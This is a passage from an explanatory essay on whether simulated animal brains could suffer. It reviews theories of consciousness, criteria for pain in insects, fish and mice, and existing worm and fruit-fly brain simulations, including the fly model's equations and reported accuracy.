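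A simplified example needs only two switches. At every step, each switch takes on the state the other just had. Anyone who knows both current states can predict both next states, which is two bits of information. If someone cuts the wires between the switches and feeds each one a random signal instead, a switch's current state no longer helps predict its next state, because that depended on the other switch. Separating the switches loses all of the information, so the pair's integrated information is two bits. If each switch had copied its own last state instead, the pair would have been just as predictable, but its integrated information would be zero because separating the switches would lose nothing.

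The theory's full formula is more complicated and uses the cut that makes the least difference. If one part drives another and gets nothing back, cutting the return direction makes no difference. A network in which signals travel only forwards therefore scores zero, even if its behaviour is sophisticated.

On this view, the parts that count are physical, so in a computer they are the transistors and memory cells rather than the simulated neurons. In a mouse's brain, one neuron physically excites the next. In the computer, the two neurons are numbers in separate memory cells that don't act on each other directly. The processor reads the first number, does some arithmetic and changes the second, then uses the same circuits for the next pair. A memory cell otherwise holds its value.

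The theory's proponents therefore expect a conventional computer to count as many tiny clusters, each with a negligible score. Loading a perfect simulation of a mouse's brain would barely change the scores, because the wiring would stay the same. A simulation run by Chalmers's clerk, who does the work of every neuron on paper, would also score very low.

On this theory, a neuromorphic chip might be a better candidate for consciousness than a conventional computer. Its physical circuits are modelled on neurons, and in some designs each simulated neuron has its own circuit. If the connections between circuits form loops, the circuits affect one another much as neurons do. Seth notes that, on this theory, a network with the right physical loops has some consciousness whatever its material. But many neuromorphic chips use one digital circuit to update hundreds of simulated neurons in turn, so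 they would share some of the conventional computer's problem.

The same mouse emulation could therefore be in agony on one machine and feel nothing on another, even if both runs produced identical spikes and squeals. A laboratory that took the theory seriously would have to inspect the hardware as well as the program.

Many people find this hard to believe, and the theory also implies that some unlikely things are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large array of simple logic gates, suitably wired, would score higher than a human brain even if it did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that such an array would be conscious. Nobody can calculate the measure for a whole brain, because the number of ways to divide a system grows too fast as parts are added. A high score for a chip would be a reason for concern only to someone who already had some confidence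 in the theory.

### A body to keep alive

Integrated information theory gives no special role to life, but Seth thinks life may be essential to consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has published his paper with 50 commentaries and his response, according to his website.

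Seth's case starts from a theory of perception in which the brain continually guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals don't match. In vision, the guesses are mostly about the outside world. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, such as its temperature and blood sugar, and these work more like targets. If blood sugar falls below the target, the body can release stored sugar or the animal can eat. Seth connects emotions and moods with this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas seeing a chair usually doesn't.

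The view is therefore especially relevant to pain. Pain feels bad, and it usually concerns damage to a body that the animal has to maintain. A simulated mouse has no living body. If it starves, the computer keeps running, and a technician can restore the mouse from yesterday's file. Someone who accepted that the simulated mouse could see, which Seth doubts, might still think that nothing could hurt it, because nothing is really at stake for it.

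Seth then applies the argument to single cells. A neuron has to keep itself alive, and some of its spikes may help protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, a spike is partly a signal and partly upkeep, and a model that copies only the signal leaves out the upkeep. Cells also continually rebuild their own material, which computers don't do. Seth suspects that this rebuilding and the brain's predictions are, in some physical sense, the same process. If he is right, a simulation without metabolism could not reproduce the experience.

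A functionalist can reply that a modeller could simulate the body too. The simulated mouse would then have to regulate its blood sugar and could die of hunger. For Seth, a virtual body helps only if computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. But it isn't obvious why the body being regulated has to be real. A patient in intensive care may have machines that breathe for him, clean his blood and feed him, and he can still be in pain. His cells are alive, so the case doesn't refute Seth, but it suggests that an animal can feel pain without having to keep its own body going. If life matters, the reason probably lies in the cells, and it is much less clear how what happens there is linked to unpleasantness.

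Some of Seth's commentators doubt the theory he builds on. One of them, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), welcomes biological naturalism in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* but thinks Seth is wrong to base it on prediction. A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, ambushing prey. Staying there spares him surprises and keeps his body in good order, but he has to leave to mate because no female will come to him. Corals release their eggs or sperm into the sea and never learn whether they chose the right moment. Godfrey-Smith concludes that animals act to bring about results, whether or not those results make their sensations more predictable.

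Others doubt that Seth has found anything unique to life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might occur in nonliving things. For example, a robot may need to keep its battery charged and its joints intact, and Seth agrees that this could be a real, though non-biological, form of self-regulation. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and argues that scientists are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious.

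Seth doesn't claim his case is conclusive. If it is right, no simulation on a conventional computer can suffer. A robot mouse with a battery to protect couldn't suffer either, unless it was also alive in some relevant sense. Seth leaves open whether something could be alive without being made of carbon compounds.

### Electrical and chemical signals

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, finds that whether copying someone's connectome would copy their mind depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On two of the main theories, a state is conscious because of its role, either as something the creature has a thought about or as something available for purposes such as reasoning and action. A simulation could have states with those roles.

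The third theory he considers is biological and comes from the philosopher Ned Block. On this theory, consciousness arises from the conversion of information between electrical and chemical forms, which happens whenever a spike releases a chemical at a synapse. A conventional computer can represent that conversion, but it contains no chemical signals.

One of Block's arguments for the theory relies on experiments in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can name only three or four letters. But if a cue given after the letters disappear indicates which row to report, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. They seem to have seen all the letters but had access to only a few, which is a problem for theories that equate being conscious of something with having access to it. The experiments are much weaker evidence that chemistry matters. A functionalist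 could say that people are conscious of the unreported letters because of some other role that information about those letters plays in the visual system.

Mandelbaum also cites neuromodulators, which act on every neuron and synapse even in *C. elegans* and can silence a whole circuit or change its frequency. Drugs can make people calm or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the brain's wiring. So a simulated worm built from the wiring diagram alone would lack much of what governs the real worm's state.

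This does not count against an emulation that includes the chemistry. Mandelbaum suggests that functionalists could place the relevant functions below the level of neurons, perhaps far below, though that might make emulation hopelessly difficult in practice. He claims only that the biological theory is still a live option, not that it is correct. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that two of his main claims are true but long known and that a third is false.

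He also suggests that wanting something may involve feeling, so a copy without feelings might have no motivation to do anything. If an emulated mouse with no real chemistry still crossed its cage to reach a painkiller, as the living mouse does, then either the emulation has feelings or that kind of motivation doesn't require them.

Block has since generalized the point. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog summary of his recent paper, he distinguishes the causal roles in a brain from the biological mechanisms that fill them. He argues that many theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary. This is hard to test in animals, because every animal we are confident is conscious has both. The doubt is reasonable, but for the same reason there is little direct evidence for it.

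Godfrey-Smith's earlier talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) raised a more specific problem for the version based on the brain's mix of electrical and chemical signals. Electrical signals are fast, and chemical synapses are easy to modify when an animal learns, so almost any complex nervous system might end up using both. That would explain why brains mix the two, but it wouldn't give us a reason to think the mixture produces experience.

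If Block's theory is right, an artificial animal could suffer only if it had real chemical signalling, perhaps because it contained living neurons. On this view, a neuromorphic chip that worked entirely by electricity could not suffer, even if it scored highly under integrated information theory.

### Brain rhythms

Godfrey-Smith doesn't think two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious, but he thinks a computer and a brain never do exactly the same things. Arguments that imagine replacing neurons with chips depend on each chip doing just what the old neuron did. He expects a chip to act slightly early or late, and such differences to add up until experience might change too.

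Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, and that a chip is good enough if its errors stay within the noise. Godfrey-Smith replies that noise is part of how neurons work, and that neurons keep changing as they are used. On its own, this objection seems too demanding, since a mouse's pain presumably survives small changes in timing. It is more serious if some particular difference between brains and computers affects feeling.

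*Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026) discusses one candidate for the feature of living tissue that suffering might depend on, the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms. The rhythms come from charged particles moving back and forth across the membranes of many cells at once, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them. They change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies and octopuses as well as in people.

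In one experiment he describes, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger one. The researchers then made the smaller object rewarding by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a brain rhythm of about 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with its flicker.

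This connects the rhythm with attention in flies, but it doesn't show that the rhythm causes attention, let alone experience. Godfrey-Smith cites somewhat stronger evidence from people, who did better at memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised. He acknowledges that many neuroscientists regard such rhythms as by-products. Block has asked him why flickering electric lights, which might affect the rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience, and Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good question.

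Godfrey-Smith thinks a computer could calculate these rhythms without having them, but that it can give spikes a kind of physical reality. A functionalist should question this distinction. On an ordinary computer, simulated spikes and rhythms are both numbers in memory, and both can change the other numbers in the right way, so it is unclear why only the spikes should count. Ruffini replies in *Computation & Consciousness* that Godfrey-Smith's argument relies on an ambiguity in what "computation" means.

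Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial fly would be a serious candidate for suffering only if its hardware had rhythms like these, which would require something resembling cell membranes, though the fly might not have to be alive. He knows of no such hardware, and he thinks people have more reason to be cautious about many animals distantly related to us than about today's computers, whatever program they run.

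*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, criticizes biological naturalists for often leaving it unclear which property computers lack or why it matters. Seth, Block and Godfrey-Smith have each named a property that brains have and computers lack. That is much easier than showing that suffering depends on the property, which none of them has done yet.

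### What experts believe

Philosophers are divided on these questions. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey had 1,785 respondents, nearly all of them academic philosophers, though not everyone answered every question. About a third accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, which made it the most popular view. About 39 per cent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, while about 35 per cent thought that some flies are conscious and 65 per cent thought that some fish are.

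The survey also asked what would happen to someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation. About 54 per cent answered that the person would die, and 27 per cent that they would survive. The 54 per cent figure is weaker evidence of doubt about conscious emulations than it looks, because someone can think the copy would be conscious but a different person.

Consciousness researchers seem more open to the idea of machine consciousness. For a 2022 paper, Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 people, mostly from that field. About two-thirds thought machines definitely or probably could be conscious, now or in the future. The sample was small, and people who found the topic interesting may have been more likely to take part.

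Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimates were a 25 per cent chance of conscious AI within ten years and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. AI researchers know how the machines work, but most don't study consciousness.

Opinion is divided enough that neither side is a fringe view, though the surveys can't show which side has better reasons. None of them asked about animals copied into software. A philosopher who expects conscious AI may be imagining future hardware with its own rhythms or metabolism, and someone who dismisses the idea that chatbots are conscious might take it much more seriously for a faithful copy of a mouse's brain.

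## Which animals can suffer, and could the signs be read in a simulation?

A faithful copy of an animal's brain could inherit the capacity to suffer only if the animal itself can suffer. Scientists now widely accept that mice and other mammals can. They disagree about fish and insects, and the evidence for the roundworm is weaker still. Small nervous systems are much easier to copy than large ones, so the most faithful simulations are likely to be of the animals whose capacity to suffer is most in doubt.

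An animal can't describe what it feels, and a flinch may reflect only nociception (the detection of harmful stimuli), so researchers look for a combination of signs. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) give the example of an injured dog that winces, limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where it was hurt and seeks out painkillers. No single sign proves that the dog is in pain, but together they make it very likely.

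### Eight criteria for pain

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, turned this kind of reasoning into a list for octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It has eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to damaging stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
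3. Neural pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own brain chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change its response to harm as one would expect if they eased pain or distress.
5. It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it compares the two on a common scale.
6. It guards, rubs or tends an injury in a way that suggests it represents where on its body the injury is.
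7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning, in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller, for instance by learning to take the drug or to prefer a place where the drug is available.

Meeting three or four criteria counts as substantial evidence of pain, and meeting five or six counts as strong evidence. In 2022, Crump and colleagues applied the list to six major groups of insects, drawing on more than 300 studies. Adult flies and cockroaches met six criteria. Adult bees, wasps and ants met four, and *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* has since made a case for a fifth. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* reports that true crabs meet five and lobsters three.

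These scores partly measure how much research people have done. Crump and colleagues found no adult insect that had clearly failed a test. Schnell reports the same for cephalopods, for which every unmet criterion reflected missing evidence. *Short research summary*, by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, presented the insect results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader complained that the tables mostly showed how much good research existed on each group. Meghan Barrett, an insect neurobiologist, replied that scientists can also use the framework to record failures. If they had excellent evidence that an order met none of the criteria, she said, they would conclude that pain was unlikely in it.

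The criteria also overlap. An animal that meets the third has already met the first two, so it can reach "substantial evidence" through the anatomy of one pathway, without any behavioral evidence. Of the eight criteria, Barrett gives particular weight to the integrative brain regions, their connection to nociceptors, and trade-offs between harm and reward.

### The fruit fly

Many experiments support the fly's six criteria, and several of the most informative are recent. Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, used flies genetically modified so that red light activates a chosen class of sensory neurons. They put the flies in a round arena and lit two of its four quarters. Most flies only paused or groomed when the light activated neurons for touch or leg position, but when it activated a set of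 neurons on the abdomen, they ran, jumped and avoided the lit quarters, and kept avoiding them for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. These abdominal neurons also responded to a probe at 40°C but not to one at room temperature.

Headless flies kicked and groomed the abdomen but never ran, so the escape depends on the brain. Jones and colleagues then traced the neurons through the connectome. Nearly half of their synapses were onto ascending neurons, which carry signals up to the brain, compared with less than 30 per cent for neurons that sense touch or leg position. Switching on one group of ascending neurons made flies jump but did not make them avoid the place where it happened. Switching on another group, which connects to brain regions involved in learning what to avoid, did make flies avoid the place.

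So flies do more than twitch away from harm, and they have partly separate pathways for escaping it and for staying away from it. It is harder to say whether the harm feels bad to them. Thirty seconds of avoidance could reflect a brief memory or a state of alertness, without any feeling. The experimenters also only switched the pathways on, so they have not yet shown that a fly needs them to avoid real heat.

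Some effects of injury last much longer. In *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026) anaesthetised flies, amputated a middle leg, and later put them on a warm surface. Healthy flies jump repeatedly at 42°C but seldom at 38°C. A day after the amputation, injured flies still behaved normally at 38°C, but after a week they jumped much more often than uninjured ones. People with nerve damage can also come to find mild warmth or a light touch painful.

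Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, had discovered the effect and traced it to the death of inhibitory neurons that normally hold back signals from the nociceptors. In their flies it lasted at least three weeks. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* reports similar hypersensitivity in another insect. Lasting sensitisation isn't among the eight criteria, and it is weaker evidence of feeling than it may look, because the inhibitory neurons die in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of the spinal cord, and spinal circuits can respond to damage without a brain, as the frog's do.

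The evidence from drugs is ambiguous. *Zoledronic acid produces analgesia by inhibiting the transient receptor potential vanilloid 1* describes flies that carry a human pain receptor. Nearly all of them avoided 46°C, but fewer did after five days on a drug that blocks the receptor. The drug may have eased their pain, but one would expect the same result if they felt nothing, because blocking the receptor weakens every response that depends on it.

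A preference for painkillers would be stronger evidence, but *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a review of insects, crustaceans and spiders, found no evidence that any of them has one. In one experiment, injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues think the test was unfair. Insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on in mammals. The bees were also offered the drug and ordinary food at the same time, so even an animal with the right receptors might not have learned which one brought relief later.

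### Trade-offs and the worm

An animal that puts up with harm for a large enough reward seems to be doing more than reacting. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bees choose between feeders, some on an unpleasantly hot surface. The bees overwhelmingly chose the cool feeders when all the sugar water was equally sweet, but most put up with the heat when the hot feeders were much sweeter. They chose before landing, so they must have used what they learned on earlier visits. Similarly, a hungry fly is less likely than a well-fed one to jump away from extreme heat, and this difference disappears if the fly has no head.

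The roundworm makes trade-offs too. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, review experiments in which a worm has to cross a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both harmful to it, to reach a smell that usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it hasn't eaten for a few hours. Described like that, its behaviour sounds much like the bee's.

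But researchers know how the worm does it. One pair of neurons detects the smell and another detects the fructose. Both pairs send signals to a neuron further on, which in effect adds the signals for going forward and subtracts those for turning back. In some cases the decision requires only three neurons. Hunger changes the outcome by weakening a feedback loop that would otherwise strengthen the danger signal. Brown and Birch find no sign that this circuit represents food, danger or the worm's own condition.

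Brown and Birch conclude that the strength of a trade-off as evidence of feeling depends on the mechanism behind it. It is better evidence if the animal combines information from several senses, remembers past outcomes and represents things in the world around it. The trade-offs of rats, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, while the worm's have none. But Brown and Birch don't conclude that worms feel nothing. One team found that worms sped up and ignored food for a while after an electric shock, and suggested that this was a form of emotion akin to fear.

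Barrett also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who says *C. elegans* fails the second criterion because it has no integrative brain region. Researchers have mapped the worm's whole nervous system, so Barrett is fairly confident that the region is absent rather than undiscovered.

There is an evolutionary argument for sentience in worms. In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond human minds* (2025), Barrett points out that if sentience evolved only once, and both people and crabs have it, then their common ancestor probably had it too. Nematode worms also descend from that ancestor, so they would be sentient unless their lineage had lost the trait. Barrett thinks it more plausible that sentience evolved several times, as eyes did, in which case the argument gives little reason to think worms are sentient. The worm remains much the weakest candidate of the four animals.

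Even for the bee, trade-offs are not strong evidence on their own. The physiologist Michel Cabanac thought that animals compare cold, hunger and sweetness by how good or bad each one feels. Brown and Birch object that the brain combines much information unconsciously, as when it controls posture, and that nobody seems to have tested whether people can make such trade-offs without conscious feeling. Pain can also interfere with trade-offs, because it disrupts people's performance on tasks that need attention and makes them overvalue immediate relief.

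### Zebrafish and mice

Neuroscientists usually work with zebrafish larvae about a week old, because their brains are small and transparent, but most of the better evidence for pain in fish comes from adults. Lynne Sneddon gave adult zebrafish a choice between a bare chamber and one with gravel and plants, which they preferred. After she injected them with acid, they moved to the bare chamber if its water contained a painkiller. A preference of this kind would meet the eighth criterion, which no insect has met. Larvae swim less in water containing a weak acid, and painkillers largely prevent this, but that is closer to the fly's response to drugs than to a preference for relief.

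Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Brian Key argue that fish can't feel pain because they have no cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. Their argument holds only if no other structure can produce pain in fish.

The evidence from rodents is much better. Brown and Birch describe an experiment in which Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a drink, and varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. The rats drank steadily more as the tunnel got warmer or the drink got sweeter, and the pattern was smooth enough that the researchers could predict how much they would drink at untested combinations.

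Painkillers allow a more direct test. In 2009 Tamara King and colleagues gave rats with a damaged spinal nerve a painkiller in one chamber and an inactive injection in another. The injured rats came to prefer the chamber where they had received the drug. Uninjured rats did not, so the drug was not simply pleasant. The injured rats seem to have valued it because it relieved something unpleasant that persisted even when nobody touched them.

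In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues separated the unpleasantness of pain from its detection in mice. They found a group of neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, that responded to painful heat, cold and pinpricks. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice still pulled a paw away from a pinprick, but they licked the paw less and tried to escape less often. The result resembles pain asymbolia in people.

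### Which criteria could a simulation meet?

A connectome shows whether there is a route from sensory neurons to integrative regions, which can settle much but not all of the first three criteria. Jones and colleagues traced the fly's abdominal neurons on a map, but they needed living flies and a hot probe to learn that the neurons respond to heat. A map of the brain alone would also leave out the nociceptors, which are elsewhere in the body.

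Meeting these three criteria should count for little in a simulation, because a connectome stored on a disk has the same routes as the running program, and nobody thinks the stored file is in pain. Anatomy is evidence in an animal because the animal is alive and using it. For a simulation, one also has to check that signals travel along the route and change what happens at the other end.

Testing the fourth criterion requires a simulation that models the chemistry a drug acts on. If the program has no counterpart to the drug's receptor, the modeller has to decide what the drug does, perhaps by turning down the nociceptors. The simulated animal will then respond less to harm, but only because the modeller programmed it to. The result is informative if the drug acts on one modelled receptor and the weaker response follows from the rest of the system.

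Recent fly research shows that a model of neurons alone could miss some of what makes animals more sensitive to harmful stimuli. Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity* that fly larvae roll away more readily after repeated activation of their nociceptors, and that this depends on octopamine, a neuromodulator. In the adult flies that Prokhorenko and Smyth injured, glial cells called astrocytes showed a burst of calcium signals four days after the amputation. When the researchers suppressed the genes behind those signals in astrocytes only, the flies never became hypersensitive but still jumped at 42°C. A simulation without glial cells might therefore respond normally to a burn but never develop the lasting effects of an injury.

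An experimenter can easily set up trade-offs in an embodied simulation and then examine how the program made the choice. If three simulated neurons explain the choice, as in the worm, it is poor evidence of feeling. Brown and Birch suggest a better test for bees. If pain captures attention, a bee standing on a hot surface might need more sugar to stay than it would when choosing from memory. A modeller could run the same comparison in a simulated bee.

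To meet the sixth criterion, the simulation needs a body with sensors in its skin. The simulated animal must also tend the right spot flexibly, for instance by changing its behaviour when it has something more urgent to do. Tending the right spot isn't enough on its own, because even Jones's headless flies groomed the abdomen when the experimenters stimulated it.

A connectome records the connections between neurons at one moment. Learning requires synapses to change, so a simulated animal whose connections all stay at a fixed strength can't form a lasting memory of where it was hurt. It might still avoid the place for half a minute, because activity can circulate in a loop of neurons after the stimulus ends. A modeller could mistake this for learning.

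The eighth criterion is the most demanding because it combines the others. The simulation needs an injury with lasting effects, a drug that acts on those effects, and synapses that can store where the animal got relief. Modellers could compare a simulated mouse's results with those of King's rats, but they would have no such comparison for a simulated fly because no living fly has passed the test.

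### Why a simulated limp is weak evidence

A dog's limp is evidence of pain partly because dogs and people inherited similar nervous systems from a common ancestor, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) points out that machines lack this shared background, and that people can "game" an indicator by building a system that displays it without whatever normally causes it.

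A simulated animal can show misleading signs of pain even if no one intends to deceive. Suppose a team trains a simulated mouse to move like the mice in videos, some of which have injured paws. The program will learn to limp because limping makes its movements match the videos more closely. The limp is evidence about the training data, and it would look the same whether or not anything in the program resembled pain.

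The problem is less serious for an emulation. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI sentience, points out in *Beyond human minds* that an emulation by definition works on the same principles as a brain, while other AI systems may work on quite different ones. But most simulations will fall between the two, with some parts copied from an animal and others adjusted until the output looked right.

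Modellers can reduce the problem by leaving some results out of the training data. They could build and adjust the simulation using data from healthy animals only, then simulate an injury. If a simulated fly that loses a leg behaves normally the next day but becomes hypersensitive within a week, as real flies do, its training can't explain the match. This would be good evidence that the modellers had copied the mechanism, though not that the mechanism involves any feeling.

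### Reading every neuron

A simulation would be much easier to study than an animal. Prokhorenko and Smyth had to dissect different flies on different days to see how the nerve cord changed. A modeller could record every simulated neuron throughout, then restart the program from just before the injury and run it again with one group of neurons silenced.

Seeing every neuron in a simulated animal would reveal how it makes a choice, but might not reveal whether it feels anything. Brown and Birch list several mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, some of them in pairs. In one pair, the animal forms the same habits either because some outcomes felt good and others felt bad, or because of a reward signal that it never experiences. An observer would find a reward signal in both cases, and would still need to know what distinguishes a felt signal from an unfelt one.

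Vision scientists have ways to study that difference in people. They can flash a picture so briefly that someone responds to it without seeing it, then compare the person's brain activity with their activity when they do see it. Brown and Birch say there is no reliable equivalent for feelings, and that researchers dispute whether unconscious feelings are possible. Theories of consciousness don't solve this problem either. According to *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, most of the prominent theories, on an obvious reading, imply that some networks of fewer than ten units are conscious.

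The amygdala neurons that Corder's team identified are perhaps the nearest thing to a neural signature of unpleasantness in mice. A modeller could look for the corresponding neurons in a simulated mouse and see whether they respond to injury and drive the same behaviour. But the researchers identified the signature by what the mice did, so it has limits even in a simulated mouse. It can't be applied directly to a fly, which has no amygdala.

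### What would a convincing result look like?

A convincing positive result would combine these tests. Suppose modellers build a mouse from its connectome and from recordings of healthy mice, and then damage a simulated nerve. Over the following days, the mouse starts to guard the affected paw and learns to prefer a chamber where it received a simulated painkiller. An uninjured copy, started from the same file, shows no preference. When the modellers silence the counterparts of Corder's neurons, the injured mouse still pulls its paw away from a pinprick but stops guarding it.

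If a simulated mouse brain reproduced the signs of suffering seen in living mice, a functionalist would have nearly as good evidence that the simulation suffers as that living mice do. Someone who thinks suffering requires living tissue would conclude only that the simulation was accurate. Even the functionalist would be unsure about an equally accurate simulation of a fly, because she would not know whether flies suffer.

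A simulated animal's failure to react would not be convincing evidence that it can't suffer, since the fault might lie in its muscles. Finding that a necessary part of the mechanism is missing would be better evidence, and complete access to the simulation makes this easier. Modellers can check every connection, as Irvine could with the worm, to see whether any route leads from the simulated nociceptors to the rest of the brain. If none does, they could be fairly confident that a pinched tail doesn't hurt the simulated animal, though it might still be capable of fear or hunger.

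The clearest example of a program that does not suffer would be one so simple that its behaviour leaves nothing to explain. A simulation of only the three neurons behind one of the worm's trade-offs would still cross to food or turn back depending on both the smell of the food and the danger of crossing, but hardly anyone would think that it suffered when it turned back.

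## Could any simulated worm, fly or mouse built so far suffer?

The simulations built so far range from a worm with 302 neurons to a mouse cortex with almost ten million. All are far from emulations, though for different reasons. One has a body that walks and feeds, but its simulated brain contributes little to that behaviour. The most detailed one has no body. A functionalist has to examine what each program contains, because neither its size nor its behaviour on a screen settles whether it could suffer.

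### The worm

The roundworm should be the easiest animal to simulate, because it has few neurons and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. In 2011, volunteers began OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the whole animal. Its programmers modelled the body as particles that behave like elastic tissue and liquid, with muscles along its length. In early demonstrations the muscles contracted to a preset rhythm, so the worm swam without input from simulated neurons.

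Later models let the neurons and the body affect each other. BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, including their shapes, and links them to a body in a simulated environment. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity roughly matched those recorded in living worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards an attractive target, as real worms do.

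A public reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint that used a simulated worm brain, described this line of work as "largely unsatisfying". Part of the difficulty is that the wiring diagram doesn't show how neurons respond to their inputs, or the chemical signals that pass between cells not joined by a synapse. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings from living worms in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread.

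A simulated worm's ability to find food is weak evidence that it feels anything. Three neurons can explain some of the real worm's choices between food and danger, and a program would need little more than a model of those neurons to reproduce those choices. Even if a team built a faithful simulation of the worm, it would still be uncertain whether worms can suffer at all.

### A fly's brain in two equations

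The fruit fly is a better candidate, because the evidence that flies feel pain is stronger. Shiu and colleagues built their model from FlyWire, a map of an adult female fly's brain. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties.

Each neuron has a voltage v, which leaks back towards a resting value E of −52 millivolts. It also has an input g, which rises or falls when other neurons spike and then fades. Two equations describe what happens between spikes:

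dv/dt = (E − v + g) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

In the first equation, the voltage moves towards E + g at a speed that depends on T, which is 20 milliseconds. In the second, the input decays at a speed that depends on τ, which is 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes. Its voltage then drops back to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

The connectome determines what each spike does to other neurons. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, a spike changes the input g of each neuron downstream by

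w = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and s is +1 if the first neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. Suppose one neuron connects to another through 100 synapses. A single spike adds 27.5 millivolts to g, but g fades faster than the voltage can follow, so the voltage rises by only about 4 millivolts. That is short of the 7 needed for a spike. Two such neurons firing together would be enough.

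Shiu and colleagues took the signs from software that predicts each synapse's transmitter from the microscope images. They treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. The only number they tuned was the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that the model's MN9 neuron responded sensibly to sugar. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) towards food.

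The model did surprisingly well for one with so little to adjust. When the researchers stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring. The model also correctly predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding. When light switched these neurons on in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. Other researchers had thought the neurons made flies like low concentrations of salt.

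Sources give three different accuracy figures for the fly model. Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions matched experiments, or 84 per cent excluding a large screen of 106 cell types. ForkLog gives about 95 per cent, which is probably the result of that screen. The screen tested which cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did, so it was right about 101 of the 106.

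Most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, however, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The 84 per cent figure is therefore the fairest guide to how well the model does on harder questions. All three figures concern feeding and grooming. They do not measure how much of a fly's brain the model reproduces, or how much it reproduces of whatever makes harm feel bad to a fly, if anything does.

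The nearest thing to an unpleasant experience in these tests was a bitter taste. Stimulating bitter-sensing neurons stopped MN9 from responding to sugar, as it does in living flies. But this result depended on assuming that glutamate is inhibitory. In real flies it can also be excitatory, and when the researchers made it excitatory throughout the model, stimulating the bitter-sensing neurons no longer suppressed MN9's response to sugar.

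This model seems to lack anything that could sustain distress. Its connections never change, and it has no hunger or other internal state. Without stimulation every neuron is silent, and each test run lasted one simulated second. Octopamine, the chemical that makes fly larvae more sensitive after repeated harm, appears only as an ordinary excitatory signal that fades within milliseconds. The effects of harm can persist only through activity that keeps circulating for a while.

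### Eon's embodied fly

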